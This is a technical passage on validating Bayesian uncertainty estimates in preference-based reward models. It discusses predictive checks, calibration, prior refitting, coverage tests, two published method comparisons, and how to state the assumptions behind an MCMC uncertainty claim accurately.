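Posterior predictive checks test the model against real choices. For each posterior draw, the program simulates new answers to the same comparisons, then compares a summary of them with the same summary of the real answers. This would show that the straight line fits a preference for medium length poorly, because most simulated people prefer length 3 to length 2 and most real people do not.

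The result depends on which summary of the data the check compares. For the population divided 75 to 25, the simulated vote totals match the real ones, but asking the same people repeatedly would expose the error. Säilynoja and colleagues also warn that these checks give optimistic results because they use the same data to fit the model and to judge it.

Held-out comparisons avoid that problem. Where the model predicts a 70% preference, about 70% of people should choose as predicted. Expected calibration error is the average difference between predicted and observed shares across bins of predictions, weighted by bin size.

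Averaging can hide errors. If the model predicts 70% for a set of mathematics answers and for an equally large set of poems, and the true shares are 60% and 80%, the 70% bin looks perfectly calibrated. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that a model can give correct probabilities for every pair and still give wrong ones for whole rankings. In one of their examples, all six rankings of three items are equally common, but the model gives the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 a probability of one third each and the other four one twelfth each. Every pair still splits 50–50, as it should, so no test on pairs can find the error.

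Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model scores four candidate answers. They converted the scores into the probability that each answer is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship was imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions, so measuring accuracy does not replace testing calibration.

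Held-out calibration has three further limits:

- It cannot separate β from the size of the rewards.
- It covers only the kinds of answers that people compared, so it reveals nothing about invented citations if no held-out answer contains one.
- It cannot tell doubt about the reward from noise in people's choices.

Asking two people the same question can help test the posterior's joint predictions. If half of the posterior draws give A a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, two people who share a reward should agree 82% of the time. If every draw gives 0.5, they should agree 50% of the time. Developers could compare predicted and actual agreement rates over many pairs. Zhou and Biyik leave evaluating such joint predictions to future work.

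### Refitting under other assumptions

When developers cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, they can still measure how much the results depend on it. They can change β, the prior or the network and run the sampler again. They should then compare predicted choices and final decisions rather than raw rewards, because changing β changes the units of the rewards.

Some conclusions depend on the prior much more than others. In the earlier example, widening the prior barely affected the estimated reward gap when 45 of 50 people preferred A, but had a large effect when everyone did. Changing the prior on a single weight also reversed the ranking of the answer with invented citations and the safe answer. Developers can use a reversal like that to decide which comparison to collect next.

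Reweighting the existing draws can sometimes replace a new run, but a new run is usually safer. Each draw's weight is its density under the new assumptions divided by its density under the old ones. For a feature that never varied in the data, halving a prior standard deviation of 1 leaves an effective sample size of 66% of the original. With ten such features, it leaves 1.6%. Doubling the standard deviation does not work even for one feature, because the weights then have infinite variance. Reweighting also cannot add a reward function that the old network could not represent.

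Agreement between refits suggests only that the result doesn't depend much on the assumptions that changed. If every refit assumes that everyone shares one reward function, they may all agree and still misrepresent people whose preferences differ.

### Tests with a known reward

Coverage tests measure how often a 95% interval contains the true reward gap. They resemble simulation-based calibration (SBC), but developers can choose the true reward and give the simulated annotators habits that the model leaves out, such as copying each other.

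A test that uses only a few convenient true rewards can make the same correct program look excellent or terrible, depending on which rewards are chosen. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that Bayesian intervals are generally calibrated only on average over the prior. Suppose a gap has the prior N(0, 1) and is measured once with a standard error of 1. The 95% interval contains the true gap 99.4% of the time if that gap is 0, but only 41% of the time if it is 3. Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 95%.

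Simulated people have only the habits someone thought to program. Developers can test with real people by telling them which reward to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but such a test does not involve people's own preferences. Nobody knows the true reward for ordinary human preferences, so nobody can measure coverage directly.

### What two recent comparisons measured

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty in language reward models: 20 small scoring networks on one frozen model, eight sets of low-rank adjustments to the model, dropout, and a Laplace approximation for a linear scoring layer. The base models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the three training sets contained about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. All the tests used RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models.

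The main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap. The Laplace layer did best in most settings, but the 20 scoring networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, the smallest set. Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 for all four methods.

The researchers set those intervals at ±2 standard deviations for the scoring networks and dropout, but ±0.5 for the Laplace layer. For a normal distribution, these intervals contain 95% and 38% of the probability. To save computation, the Laplace calculation also omits the factor p(1 − p) from the information in each comparison. That factor is at most 0.25, so wherever the data dominate the prior, the reported standard deviation is at most half of what a Laplace approximation with the factor included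 would give. The interval then contains at most about 20% of the Laplace posterior's probability.

*RewardUQ* also checks the bounds on predicted preferences, but it penalises them only if the observed frequency falls outside them. A model that always predicted "between 0% and 100%" would have no error on this measure. These tests are reasonable for checking whether an interval is useful, but not whether it matches a posterior. The comparison includes no MCMC method, so it gives no evidence about sampling.

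Zhou and Biyik's comparison does include one. Their method, PreferenceEKF, updates a Gaussian distribution after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing estimate. They compared it with MCMC on the last layer, an ensemble of five networks, a Laplace approximation and dropout. The 12 tasks involved simulated robots and mazes. For each method, simulated people answered eight initial questions and then 60 more, using the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 7.

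The main measure was the log-likelihood of held-out choices, averaged over the course of learning and normalised. PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, Laplace by 0.21 and dropout by 0.25. Its 0.01 lead over last-layer MCMC was not significant (p = 0.064). MCMC was therefore about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble and 0.20 ahead of Laplace, although the paper does not test these differences.

This is encouraging for sampling, but the methods were not approximating the same posterior. MCMC varied only the last layer, the Laplace approximation covered the whole network, and PreferenceEKF worked in 200 directions with its own prior and noise settings. Zhou and Biyik found that PreferenceEKF's performance was sensitive to all of these settings. The gap between MCMC and Laplace could come from differences in the prior or in which weights each method covered, as well as from Laplace's Gaussian shape.

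Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method produced the reward, but this is weak evidence that the rewards were equally good. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that on many benchmarks of this kind, replacing every reward with zero or a constant produces policies as good as those trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik included a zero-reward policy for this reason, and it did perform at the lower end on most tasks.

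Neither comparison measures how close any method came to the true posterior. This could be tested for Zhou and Biyik's last layer. With 64 features, a normal prior and the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the posterior has a single peak, and a long HMC run would provide a reliable reference. Researchers could then give each method the same prior, likelihood and weights, and compare its means and standard deviations for many reward gaps with those from the HMC run.

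### The layers side by side

| Layer | Does MCMC remove the assumption? | What goes wrong | Which check detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior on the weights | No | It sets the size of rewards when everyone agrees, and the uncertainty about features that never varied | Refitting with wider and narrower priors |
| Network and features | No | Every draw ignores a quality that the features lack | Refitting with other features; predictive checks, if the quality varies in the data |
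| Bradley–Terry formula | No | One reward stands in for a divided population; copied labels make intervals too narrow | Predictive checks on single pairs and cycles; repeated questions to the same people; records of who gave each label |
| β | No | Each answer counts as too much or too little evidence | Questions with a known reward; refitting with other values |
| Posterior temperature | No | Every interval shrinks or widens | SBC with choices simulated at T = 1 |
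| Length of the run and starting points | Only in the limit of infinitely many steps | Chains miss modes or give them the wrong weights | R-hat and effective sample size for reward gaps; SBC |
| Minibatches | Usually only as the step size goes to zero | The width depends on step size and batch size | SBC; new runs with smaller steps and larger batches |

### Rewriting the claim

Take the sentence "We use MCMC, so our reward uncertainty is assumption-free." An accurate report could read as follows, with invented figures:

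> Our 95% credible intervals depend on a model in which the reward is a weighted sum of 512 features from a frozen language model. The weights have independent normal priors, scaled so that the reward gap between two typical answers has a standard deviation of 2. We assume that all annotators share one reward, judge independently and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. We sampled the weights with HMC at posterior temperature 1, using all 10,000 comparisons at every step. We ran four chains from different starting points and kept 1,000 draws from each. For 500 reward gaps, including 200 that involved answers the trained system wrote, R-hat was at most 1.01 and the effective sample size was at least 400. In 400 simulated datasets, the ranks showed no clear departure from uniformity. Doubling the prior standard deviation widened the intervals by 80% for the trained system's answers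 and by 4% for familiar answers. Setting β to 0.5 or 2 changed which answer ranked first for 3% of prompts. With features from a second language model, 15% of the estimated gaps fell outside the original intervals. The intervals do not include uncertainty about the features, β or the choice formula.

If the developers had used minibatches, the second paragraph would have to give the batch size, the step size, and how much the intervals changed when they halved the step size. If there is room for only one sentence, they could write, "Given our features, our normal prior and Bradley–Terry choices with β = 1, we estimated the posterior by MCMC without restricting its shape, and found no sign that the chains had failed to converge."
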